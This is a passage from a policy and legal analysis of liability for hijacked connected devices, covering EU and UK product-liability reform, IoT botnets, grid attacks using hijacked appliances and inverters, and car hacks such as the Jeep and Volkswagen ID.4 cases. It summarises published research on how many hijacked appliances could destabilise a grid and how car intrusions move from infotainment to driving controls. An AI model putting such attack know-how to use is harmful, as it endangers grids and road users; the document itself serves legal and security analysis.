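About two months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, only Hungary and Croatia had written the Directive into national law, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its Act on 27 October, so at least three states had adopted the rules before the deadline. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until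 the state has written it into national law, so the neighbour's rights may at first depend on where she lives.

The Directive is supposed to produce the same rules everywhere, but national laws already differ. Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of the complexity presumption, which makes it easier for claimants to use. German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities. This could help after a hijack, because the manufacturer's cloud supplier may hold the only good record of the intruder's commands. However, a third party's refusal to disclose does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

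Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, had doubted in April whether a national legislature had the power to extend disclosure in this way, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Any hijack-liability rule faces a wider constraint, because Article 3 bars member states from making product liability stricter or milder than the Directive, except where the Directive expressly allows it. Outside those exceptions, a state could not give hijack victims a more generous claim for defective products. It has more freedom to make operators strictly liable, because the Directive does not affect national liability rules that don't depend on a product being defective.

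### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 directive. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, set out to consider whether the Act's definition of a product should include software. On 8 October 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that it should.

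The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes rules that resemble the Directive in many ways. They would treat software and AI systems as products however suppliers deliver them, and allow compensation for destroyed data and for damage to property that people use both privately and for work. Claimants who face exceptional difficulties with evidence would get a rebuttable presumption of defect. The existing defences would stay, with changes to make them work for digital products. Those changes matter a great deal to the neighbour because they will determine whether a British manufacturer can still argue that a flaw in an updatable machine arose after sale.

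The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government will then decide whether to legislate. Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland must apply the Directive from the same date as the EU under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September 2026.

### American claims over cars that nobody had hacked

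Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The disagreement matters less for a lawnmower, which is plainly a product, than for an app or a server from a separate company.

Anyone who sues in federal court also needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by owners who claimed that paying too much for hackable cars was an injury. The owners could not show that anyone had hacked such a car outside a controlled environment, according to Wiley Connect's *Suing over Technology Security Still Requires Standing, but For How Long?*, and the court did not accept overpayment as an injury.

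Judge Yandle relied on *Cahen* when she dismissed *Flynn*, the Jeep case. She found no demonstrable effect on the market for the owners' vehicles, such as falling resale values, and no risk so immediate that the owners had to stop driving. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), which comments on such cases from a pro-business perspective, welcomed the decision as a victory for makers of other connected products too.

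These rulings would not block the injured neighbour's claim, because she can show the court her medical bills. But owners of the same mower who have not been hurt will find it hard to use a federal damages claim to make the manufacturer fix the flaw, however dangerous it is. The Directive would not help them either, so before an injury the manufacturer is likely to fix the flaw only if regulators intervene or it fears future claims.

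### Should manufacturers bear this liability?

The main argument for the Directive is that manufacturers keep control over a product after they sell it. The German government made this point when it introduced its bill, saying that manufacturers can use updates and digital services to avoid defects long after a product has left the factory, according to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Justice minister Stefanie Hubig, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, argued more simply that the consumer suffers the same damage whether the iron breaks or the software misbehaves. That is a reason to compensate victims of bad software, but only the manufacturer's continuing control explains why the manufacturer should pay.

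At the Bundestag's hearing in April, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the bill would make products more expensive, did too little to protect trade secrets and could endanger Germany as a place to do business. For ordinary injuries, the compensation itself should be affordable. If a manufacturer had 100,000 mowers in use and five accidents a year like the neighbour's, compensation would cost about €2 per mower each year.

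Legal costs are harder to predict, and Jones Day expects more and larger lawsuits because of the new presumptions, the transfer of claims and outside funding for litigation. The consumer federation vzbv, by contrast, wanted victims to have a right to evidence before going to court. Wagner saw little need for this, since a manufacturer with good evidence would have a reason to show it early to deter a hopeless claim.

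Volunteers write much of the open-source code inside commercial products and could not pay for the harm it might cause. The European Union's liability rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such code into a mower is liable for its defects, but the volunteers are not. This seems right under the test of who can prevent the hijack, since the manufacturer chose the code and can send out a correction. But it cannot make the volunteers write the correction, so it may have to employ people who understand the code.

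A manufacturer could fairly complain if it had to pay for an attack that no expert could have anticipated, but the defence for undiscoverable defects partly answers this objection. Member states can withdraw that defence for particular types of product or keep existing laws that exclude it. Finland's draft does not allow it, while Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it, partly because insurers would otherwise find the risk hard to price. Even where it remains, the defence may become harder to use as AI systems improve at finding flaws, because a manufacturer can hardly claim that a flaw was undiscoverable if a widely available model could have found it in an afternoon.

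## Routers, cameras and other household devices

Intruders already hijack millions of routers, cameras and other household devices, so these devices are a useful baseline for judging cars, robots and other machines that can injure people directly.

### Floods and relays

In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted four botnets, networks of hijacked devices controlled together. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and routers. The operators sold access to other criminals. Both groups used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood servers with traffic until they stop responding, and sometimes demanded money from the victims.

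Two of the four, Aisuru and KimWolf, are closely related. According to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026), they controlled more than two million Android devices, most of them off-brand televisions, and in November 2025 produced a record flood of 31.4 terabits per second that lasted 35 seconds. If two million devices had sent equal shares of the traffic, each would have sent about 16 megabits per second, roughly the rate needed to stream a high-resolution film, and less than 70 megabytes in total, which few households would notice.

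Criminals also use household devices as relays to hide the source of a break-in. The Hacker News describes a network called IPIDEA, whose apps turned people's Android devices into relays without their knowledge. Google disrupted the network in January 2026. One relay may contribute more to a break-in than one camera does to a flood of traffic, but the intruder could easily have used another relay.

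Some victims of the four botnets lost tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose a victim lost $50,000 in a flood of traffic from 100,000 devices. Each device's share would be 50 cents, and to collect it the victim would have to match an IP address to a household, often with the help of an internet provider in another country. If one company had made a fifth of the devices, its share would be $10,000, which could be worth claiming, but an IP address does not usually reveal who made the device.

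Even the number of devices is uncertain. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives an estimate of one to four million devices for Aisuru and KimWolf. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* reports that the security company Qrator Labs counted 13.5 million devices in the largest botnet it tracks, ten times as many as a year earlier. A court would struggle to divide the harm equally among devices without knowing how many there were.

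### Heaters and chargers that switch on together

A hijacked heater or car charger can contribute to physical harm far away because it uses a lot of electricity. A power grid must keep supply and demand nearly equal at all times. If demand jumps, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. Automatic controls then raise output, but if the frequency falls too far first, protective switches disconnect the generators to prevent damage. The extra power may also overload a transmission line. When that line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then fail too.

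Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an intruder switching on many high-power appliances at once. The number of appliances needed is

N = fD / w

where D is the total demand on the grid, f is the fraction by which the intruder raises it, and w is the power each appliance uses. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, D was about 21 gigawatts. A 1 per cent rise would therefore take 210,000 air conditioners of one kilowatt each, or 30,000 car chargers of seven kilowatts. In the simulation, that rise led to 263 line failures and cut off 86 per cent of demand.

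The Princeton researchers studied frequency on a much smaller model grid, with nine connection points and 315 megawatts of demand. A 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected all its generators. An attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters to cause that rise.

The Polish result depended heavily on the state of the grid. At the same grid's summer peak in 2004, a 1 per cent rise in demand caused one line to fail and no customer lost power, while a 10 per cent rise cut off 46 per cent of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the grid held up better in 2004 partly because fewer lines were close to full capacity. They also acknowledge that they did not fully model the grid's existing protections, so their chains of failures may be worst cases. An intruder would also need all the appliances to be on the same grid, whereas a botnet can flood a website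 from anywhere.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added the missing protections. One of the most important is load shedding, which automatically disconnects blocks of customers, but not hospitals, when the frequency falls to certain levels. On the nine-point model, a 15 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator without load shedding, but with it the grid dropped 15 per cent of its demand and recovered.

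They then modelled a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. A 1 per cent rise in demand, equal to about 822,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 hertz without disconnecting any generators or customers. The most powerful attacks, which would take more than eight million air conditioners, could split the grid into separate parts or trigger load shedding. Huang and colleagues concluded that a complete blackout would be very difficult to cause.

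This model seems the better guide to a large grid, although outsiders cannot check it because the grid's operator required confidentiality. Load shedding also does harm, since the people it disconnects lose their heating or income for a while. The researchers assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) found in simulations that an attack aimed at a grid's weak points succeeded more often and needed fewer devices. On this evidence, a national blackout caused by household appliances is unlikely, but a serious regional outage is credible.

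### Solar inverters

More recent concern has centred on solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into current the grid can use. If an intruder switches off many inverters, the grid loses supply, which affects its frequency in much the same way as a jump in demand. A hijacked home battery can both stop supplying power and start drawing it.

*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (Davidson, Müller-Mienack and colleagues, 2025) is a risk assessment that the trade association SolarPower Europe commissioned from the consultancy DNV. It found that an intruder who compromised 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could cause significant problems across Europe's grid, according to *The solar industry warns* (Colaluce, 2025). At five kilowatts per home, that is 600,000 homes. Hijacking their inverters one by one would be a huge task, but some manufacturers' servers can command very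 large numbers of inverters.

Known attacks have been much smaller. In PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’*, Uri Sadot mentions an attack on 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis, and others reported in Ukraine. Sadot leads SolarPower Europe's work on digitalisation and runs a solar security consultancy. Euronews (2025) reports that the Spanish grid company Red Eléctrica and the Portuguese government ruled out a cyberattack as the cause of the Iberian blackout, though some commentators had blamed one.

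The EU classes solar inverters as high-risk in a security doctrine, according to PV Tech's *EU identifies solar inverters as ‘high-risk’ in new Security Doctrine*. SolarPower Europe's *New report* calls for mandatory security controls designed for solar equipment and for limits on remote control from outside the EU. Such limits might reduce the risk that a foreign government orders a manufacturer to switch off inverters, but they would do less against an ordinary intruder, who could break into a badly protected server in Europe just as easily.

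### What manufacturers must do before anyone is harmed

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for most products that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a correction or other remedy becoming available. These reporting duties also apply to products sold before the Act, so they cover the routers and cameras already in people's homes.

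From 11 December 2027, manufacturers selling new products will also have to provide secure default settings, remove known exploitable vulnerabilities before sale and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that breaks the main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 requires less. Since April 2024, manufacturers have had to avoid shared default passwords, give people a way to report vulnerabilities and state how long they will supply security updates. The law does not set a minimum update period, so a manufacturer can comply by stating a short one. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

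Neither law compensates victims of a flood, but the European reports could help them, because a manufacturer that has warned the authorities about a vulnerability cannot later claim that it didn't know about it.

Old devices are harder to deal with because even a perfect fix does nothing for a router whose owner never installs it, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting the model years ago. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports that a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers still appeared in attack traffic that the security company Zscaler blocked. The two device types in the title are routers and cameras. The figures may not be typical of homes, since they describe only the traffic that Zscaler blocked.

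A firewall doesn't always protect a device. The U.S. Justice Department says the KimWolf and JackSkid botnets infected devices that a firewall would traditionally shield from the internet. Households can install updates and replace old equipment, but it would be unfair to expect them to defeat a criminal business that infects millions of devices.

### Nash's case for victims elsewhere

In *Smart Device Manufacturer Liability and Redress for Third-Party Cyberattack Victims*, Nash (2023) argues that manufacturers should sometimes compensate people harmed through someone else's hijacked device. His main reason is that the manufacturer controls whether a household can change its camera's software and whether the camera receives updates.

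Nash thinks that these victims have no claim under product liability law because they neither own nor use the device. This seems too strong, since an injured bystander could sue even under the 1985 directive he discusses. The bigger problem is that a flood usually causes a business purely financial loss, which product liability does not cover.

Nash therefore turns to negligence and proposes a narrow claim against manufacturers that fail to fix publicly known vulnerabilities within a reasonable time. A manufacturer would not be liable if nobody had discovered the vulnerability, or if the attacker had tricked the user into running malicious code. He considers this duty manageable because public databases list known vulnerabilities and much of the software in these devices comes from projects that publish fixes. He also expects legal security standards to help by keeping the duty from lasting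 for the whole life of every device.

The victim would still have to persuade a court to recognise a new duty of care. English courts ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties were sufficiently close, and whether a duty would be fair and reasonable. Closeness looks hardest to prove for a victim on another continent. Nash found no case in which a court had held a manufacturer close enough to a stranger whom a criminal had harmed with its product. English negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial loss, so his approach would probably help few victims of traffic floods even if a court accepted the duty.

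### The five questions

| Question | Routers, cameras and similar devices | Heaters, chargers, batteries and inverters |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm can a hijack do? | Tens of thousands of dollars for some flood victims, but almost nothing per device | Little per device, but possibly a regional outage if enough switch together |
| Who could have prevented it? | Mainly the manufacturer; the household can install updates and replace old devices | The manufacturer or whoever runs the server; the grid operator can limit the damage |
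| Who can pay? | Large manufacturers, but not most households or obscure sellers | Large manufacturers, up to a point, but not most households |
| Can the victim prove it? | The flood, yes; the devices and their makers, rarely | Grid records would show the disturbance, and server records might show its cause |
| What does existing law leave uncovered? | Most financial losses | Most financial losses, and injuries where the victim cannot prove a defect or carelessness |

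A hijack-liability rule should exclude households with ordinary devices, because claims against them would cost more to enforce than they recovered. Manufacturers are better targets, but fines for weak security would work better than compensation claims, because a regulator can test a camera without first tracing an attack to it. Nash's claim for known vulnerabilities could also help where the victim can identify the manufacturer.

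The case for covering grid-connected devices is stronger, provided the defendant is the company that can control them in large numbers. A household with one charger should still be exempt. The threshold should depend on how much power one company can switch relative to demand on the grid, rather than on the power of each device, because 30,000 ordinary chargers can matter more than one large industrial heater. A company that controls 200 megawatts could black out a small island, but that amount is only about a quarter of one per cent of demand on the grid that Huang and colleagues modelled.

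## Cars: security approval and liability for a hacked vehicle

A single hijacked car can kill someone. Unlike routers, cars are subject to official security approval, compulsory insurance in most countries, and old rules about who pays when a thief drives them.

### From the radio to the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes, airbags and windows. Many of them exchange messages over a shared internal network, usually a CAN bus. Engineers designed the CAN bus in the 1980s for cars with no outside connections. Its basic messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a brake computer may be unable to distinguish a genuine command from an intruder's.

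An intruder outside the car usually starts with a part that has a radio connection, such as the infotainment unit, which handles music, maps and phone calls. Controlling that unit may be enough to listen to the occupants or track the car. To affect the driving, the intruder also has to get past a gateway, a computer that filters messages between the infotainment unit and the units that control the car, and then send a command that the brakes or steering will accept. Some control units accept certain commands only at low speed.

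In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek completed every stage of an attack on a Jeep. They reached the car over the mobile phone network from miles away, while a journalist was driving it, and cut its transmission on a highway. They also disabled its brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to correct the software.

Newer cars have more security barriers, but researchers still get past some of them. Evdokimov and Motspan (2025), in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, presented an attack that started with a Bluetooth weakness, got past the gateway's filtering and let an attacker control "critical body elements" over the internet.

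### The Volkswagen ID.4

In November 2026, the Hungarian security firm PCA Cyber Security showed journalists how it could take over parts of an electric Volkswagen. According to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*, the researchers turned up the heating, worked the wipers and sunroof, tracked the car, recorded a conversation inside it and read messages on a connected phone. They used an administrator account that had no password and flaws in the car's Bluetooth software, which came from OpenSynergy, a supplier that sells it to several carmakers.

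Nobody demonstrated control of the steering, brakes or accelerator, as Rinnovabili's *Attacco hacker Volkswagen* points out, though a sunroof opening in heavy rain could force a driver to stop. Volkswagen says intruders cannot reach the driving controls and that customers were never in danger. Its account seems a fair description of what PCA showed, but is less reassuring about a better attack. The Greek motoring site Autotypos reports that the researchers bypassed the protection isolating the infotainment system from other parts of the car, and SecurityWeek notes that earlier researchers had moved from infotainment to more critical systems.

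An attacker using the PerfektBlue Bluetooth flaws has to be near the car. In 2025 Volkswagen said an attack would work only within 5 to 7 metres, with the ignition on, the car in pairing mode and someone accepting the connection, according to SC Media's *Widespread automobile hacking likely with PerfektBlue Bluetooth bugs*. PCA warns that some manufacturers' settings may expose the flaws before pairing. Even so, anyone who wanted to hijack a thousand cars this way would have to get near each one, which an attack through the carmaker's servers would not require.

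Cybernews says Volkswagen took 18 months to fix the problem. Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026) cites a PCA document saying that PCA first alerted Volkswagen on 19 June 2024, more than 28 months before the update for the oldest affected software began to reach cars. Cybernews may be counting from a later report of further weaknesses in the ID.4. Volkswagen says it corrected newer versions quickly, but older ones took longer because it had to change a planned update and go through new security processes.

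Cars with version 3 of the software receive the correction over the air, while those with version 4 have to visit a workshop, according to Clubic's *Écoute de l'habitacle et suivi GPS* (2026). Volkswagen has not announced a recall. For version 3, the owner must agree to over-the-air updates, already have version 3.7 and charge the battery to at least 50 per cent, according to ecomento's *VW bringt Batterie-Vorkonditionierung per Update in ältere ID.-Modelle* (2026). As that title suggests, the update's main attraction is a function that warms the battery before fast charging. It also includes security corrections, but an owner who thought it was about winter charging might reasonably put it off until winter.

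### Alarms that dealers installed

Sometimes the carmaker has nothing to do with the weakness. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, University of California San Diego, 2026) examined six Bluetooth systems that dealers or owners add to finished cars, and found three robust and three with critical weaknesses. Most of the vulnerable cars have an alarm called KARR, which dealers use to manage stock and prevent theft, then offer to buyers as a paid extra. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* estimates that at least 2.2 million cars are vulnerable, up from the 1.4 million identified in the study. Most came from dealers in Southern California.

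All the KARR devices used the same secret key, so working it out gave the researchers access to every one. A thief about five yards away could unlock the doors or stop a parked car from starting, but the device cannot stop a running engine. The likely harm is therefore theft or a stranded driver, although the vulnerable systems connect to sensitive wiring, including the ignition and the CAN bus.

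Making these owners pay would be hard to justify. The device stays active even if the buyer declined the upgrade, and removing it means opening the dashboard and cutting wires. The researchers reported the weakness in January 2025. Acrisure, the company behind KARR, released a fix on 20 July 2026, but each owner has to install it through an app. If half of them did, about 1.1 million cars would still be exposed, and someone who bought one second-hand in Canada may never have heard of KARR. Acrisure was in a much better position than the owners to prevent this. The researchers suggest that such systems should require someone to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect, which sounds inexpensive.

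### What a carmaker must show before selling a car

Countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) include cybersecurity in type approval, the official approval a vehicle model needs before it may be sold. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles, trailers, motorcycles and other light vehicles if they have at least one electronic control unit.

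The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding risks, testing protections, managing suppliers, and watching for and responding to attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years. The procedures must cover development, production and the period after production, which ends only when no vehicle of that type is still in operation. That last period could be far longer than the ten years for which a manufacturer is normally liable under the EU's Product Liability Directive. But the regulation requires manufacturers only to deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with threats that need a response. It doesn't set a number of days, so it is hard to say whether Volkswagen's 18 or 28 months would have been too long.

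An authority must then approve each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in an annex. The annex covers the carmaker's servers, communication channels, updates, human mistakes, external connections, the car's data and code, and weak design. The threats it lists include false satellite positions, tampered brake settings, erased event logs, and an attacker tricking an innocent owner into helping. The last of these fits the ID.4, because somebody in the car had to accept the connection.

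The manufacturer must protect against the risks it finds, test those protections, and equip the vehicle to detect attacks and support a forensic investigation. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, concentrating on the highest risks. These checks can show whether the manufacturer has taken security seriously, but they cannot establish that the car has no exploitable flaws.

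At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring has found and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its approval for the vehicle types concerned. It could not keep selling those types without approval, so the penalty is severe, perhaps too severe for an authority to use over one slow correction.

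The British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, gives the EU's dates for Regulation 155 in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. For most cars, buses and goods vehicles, the regulation has applied to new types since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024. For small production series, the dates are July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for existing ones. The guidance gives no separate dates for Great Britain, so the EU deadlines may not apply to vehicles approved only for the British market.

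### Rules for updates

The companion rules, *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), cover software updates. A manufacturer again needs type approval as well as a certified system for managing updates. For each update, it must record the purpose, the functions affected, any effect on the vehicle's approval and confirmation that the update passed its checks. If installing an update could make driving unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. According to the certification company UL, the manufacturer must also be able to restore the previous state if an update fails.

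Manufacturers can also give approved software an identification number, so inspectors can check which version a car has. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that a UN forum has since adopted amendments to the regulation that make these numbers mandatory in some cases. The number could help a victim show that a car was running outdated software on the day of an accident.

The rules for informing owners are weaker. Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must tell the user the update's purpose, which "could include" whether it is for safety or security. An owner might therefore install or refuse an update without learning that it stops strangers from taking control of the car. This matters more because the law also holds owners responsible for neglecting updates.

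For most cars and goods vehicles, the EU began applying Regulation 156 in July 2022 to new types whose manufacturers send updates that affect approved characteristics, and in July 2024 to other new types. The final deadline, in July 2029, is for vehicles that one company builds and another completes.

### One authority or two

A manufacturer can currently get its management-system certificate from one country's authority and its type approval from another's. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to require that the same authority issue both under each regulation. Its supporters want one authority to have all the relevant information and the manufacturer to know where to report.

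The ID.4 shows why this could matter. Suppose authority A certified a carmaker's procedures and authority B approved the car. If the carmaker takes two years to correct a flaw, authority A knows that the carmaker's procedures are slow, while authority B knows which cars are at risk, and each may expect the other to act. But a manufacturer that has used two authorities for years might have to repeat a long audit without changing anything in its cars. Germany backed the proposal at a UN working group's London meeting that summer, but the group did not settle the matter and planned a separate meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026).

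### Older cars and added parts

The rules do not apply to cars that were already on the road when they took effect. An ID.4 registered in 2021, for example, did not have to meet Regulation 155. The rules are also somewhat more lenient for types first approved before July 2024. If the manufacturer could not have developed the type under a certified system, it only has to show that it adequately considered cybersecurity. If a protection is technically impossible on that model, the manufacturer can also substitute another suitable one.

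Aftermarket parts are a larger gap. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and the regulation leaves replacement parts to other laws. A carmaker must secure any part of the vehicle's system that it provides for outside software, but it can hardly test an alarm that a dealer wires in after delivery. Britain has asked the UN working group to consider approving components too, and one of its examples, an added device that controls vehicle functions, would fit KARR well. But KARR's main market is the United States, which does not use UN type approvals, so a UN rule would not have covered most cars fitted with KARR.

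Neither regulation provides compensation. If a hijacked car hits a pedestrian, the carmaker's certificate may help show what the carmaker promised to do, but the pedestrian still needs a claim against someone under another law.

### A hacked car in three countries

Suppose an intruder hijacks a parked car, drives it into a pedestrian and is never found. The pedestrian may have a claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective. Otherwise, much depends on how the law treats the car's keeper. The keeper is the person who has the use of the car and normally pays its running costs, usually the owner or a long-term lessee.

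Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a car's keeper strictly liable for harm from its operation, unless force majeure caused the harm. But if someone uses the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead. The keeper also remains liable only if the keeper's own fault made the use possible, for example by leaving the key in the ignition. Legislators had joyriders in mind, but a hacker who drives the car away probably fits the wording. An injured pedestrian would then have to claim against the hacker, who may be impossible to find, instead of the insured keeper. Germany's compensation fund for road victims may help if the hacker caused the injury deliberately.

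The exception fits much less well if the keeper is driving when the intruder disables the brakes, because the keeper is still using the car. The keeper would probably remain strictly liable unless a court treated the hack as force majeure. It seems odd that the pedestrian should have a better claim because an innocent person was at the wheel.

Japan also makes keepers liable for most injuries, with narrow defences. In 2018, a transport ministry study group and then the government proposed treating a hacked automated car like a stolen one. The keeper would not be liable, and the victim would claim from the state scheme that already compensates people hit by stolen or unidentified cars. That scheme covers death and injury up to fixed limits, but not property damage. A keeper who had neglected necessary security measures, such as installing updates, could still be liable.

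Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The policy may exclude the policyholder's own injuries if the accident resulted from a failure to install a safety-critical update that the policyholder knew or should have known about. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but it can recover the money from that policyholder as far as the policy allows. It can also claim against anyone else responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

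The British Act may not apply when a human hacker steers a car remotely. As enacted, it treats a car as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it, and the hacker is an individual. An AI system that does the same thing is not, so the pedestrian's claim could depend on whether the intruder was a human or an AI system, which is probably the hardest thing to prove. This part of the Act does not cover ordinary cars, such as the Jeep, whoever or whatever hijacks them.

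| | Careful keeper | Keeper who neglected a relevant update |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The intruder is liable instead of the keeper, if the hijack counts as unauthorised use | The keeper is probably liable too |
| Japan, under the 2018 plan | The state scheme pays for injuries | The keeper may be liable |
| Great Britain, if the 2018 Act applies | The insurer pays | The insurer pays the pedestrian and may recover from the keeper |

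All three approaches rely heavily on updates, and the two recent hacks show how difficult that could be. For most of the period after PCA's first warning, the owner of an older ID.4 had no fix to install. A fix was available in November 2026, but the update's most visible feature was about charging. A KARR owner may not know that the device exists. A keeper should be liable for neglecting an update only if it was available, its notice clearly stated that it prevented a dangerous hijack, and it would have stopped the attack that happened.

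### What an American court might do

*Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019), a study for the research organisation RAND, works through four hypothetical attacks. In the first, a hacker disables a car and demands a ransom. In the second, a hacker takes over an officer's car on a military base and drives it into a jet. In the third, hackers alter traffic lights and cause crashes. In the fourth, malware in a rental car spreads to the rental company's computers and exposes customers' credit cards.

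RAND concluded that existing American law could probably deal with small and medium attacks. The likely defendants are owners, operators, distributors, and manufacturers of vehicles, parts and software. Public bodies are also likely defendants if their carelessness with roads or signals enabled the attack, though state and local bodies may have immunity, depending on the state. An owner might be liable for rejecting an important security update that would have kept the hacker out.

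The case of the jet is the clearest example of a hijacked car. The officer had probably done nothing wrong, so the air force's best claim would be against the manufacturer. The air force might have to show that the attack was foreseeable and that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Winkelman and colleagues expect courts to look closely at whether anyone had exploited the weakness before. That gives manufacturers a reason to follow news of attacks, but it also means the second victim may have a much better claim than the first. In Germany, even if the keeper were strictly liable, the Road Traffic Act limits compensation for property damage to €1 million, or €2 million if an automated driving function caused it, which would cover little of the cost of a fighter jet.

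RAND's conclusion means that courts already have suitable legal categories, not that victims will win. Fichtner and Strader's search, which ran to 2021, found no American decision that compensated anyone for a hijacked device. RAND expected that a very large attack could bankrupt defendants and leave victims unpaid, and suggested considering public reinsurance.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is less confident in product liability. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he argues that the industry prefers it because such claims are expensive and difficult for victims, who are more likely to lose them. He says carmakers have also persuaded some states to hold owners, fleet operators or even the computer responsible for an automated car's driving. His essay is an argument rather than a study of cases, and it is about mistakes by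 remote human helpers, not hackers. But if he is right about these laws, they may place liability for a hijack on the party that could have done least to prevent it.

The best American evidence about insecure cars comes from ordinary theft. For years, Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an immobiliser, the device that stops an engine from starting without the right key. Videos showing how to steal them spread on social media, and thefts rose sharply in 2022. In February 2023, the US road safety regulator linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. The companies offered free anti-theft software for about 8.3 million cars and agreed to settle a class action by owners.

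These owners were in a stronger position than the claimants in *Cahen* and *Flynn*, because thieves had stolen or damaged many of the cars. Several cities also sued, saying the thefts had endangered the public and used up police time. In November 2023, a federal judge in California allowed most of the cities' claims to continue. The judge accepted that criminals' actions do not automatically excuse a manufacturer, but the ruling came before any trial. A settlement also does not establish that a manufacturer was liable.

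The comparison with hacking has limits. The missing immobiliser was easy to explain to a judge because most other new cars had one, and thousands of thefts had made further thefts foreseeable. A new flaw in Bluetooth software would be neither easy to explain nor foreseeable. KARR is closer to the immobiliser case, because a shared key is also a simple shortcut and its maker has known about the weakness since January 2025. If thieves start exploiting it, a victim whose car was stolen in 2027 could cite both facts.

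### Should the rule cover cars?

Judged by the harm they could do, cars clearly belong in the rule, and heavy lorries even more so. The evidence for remote driving still comes from researchers rather than criminals, and a Bluetooth attack reaches one car at a time, but one successful attack could kill several people. The case for covering an alarm that only unlocks doors is weaker, and ordinary theft law and insurance probably deal with most of that harm.

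The carmaker can usually do the most to prevent a hijack. For a device added to the car, the device's maker can do more than the carmaker, and the dealer can at least tell the buyer that the device is there. The keeper can mainly just install updates, so holding the keeper liable would do little to prevent hijacks. The keeper may still be a reasonable source of compensation, because most keepers have motor insurance, at least where the policy does not exclude hacks.

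Proof is also easier than with a router, because the pedestrian knows which car caused the injury and newer vehicle types must support forensic investigation. But Regulation 155 does not give the pedestrian a right to the data, an intruder may erase the car's logs, and an older car may have kept none. A hijack-liability rule for cars should therefore give victims access to the records and should not require them to show whether the intruder was a person or an AI system.

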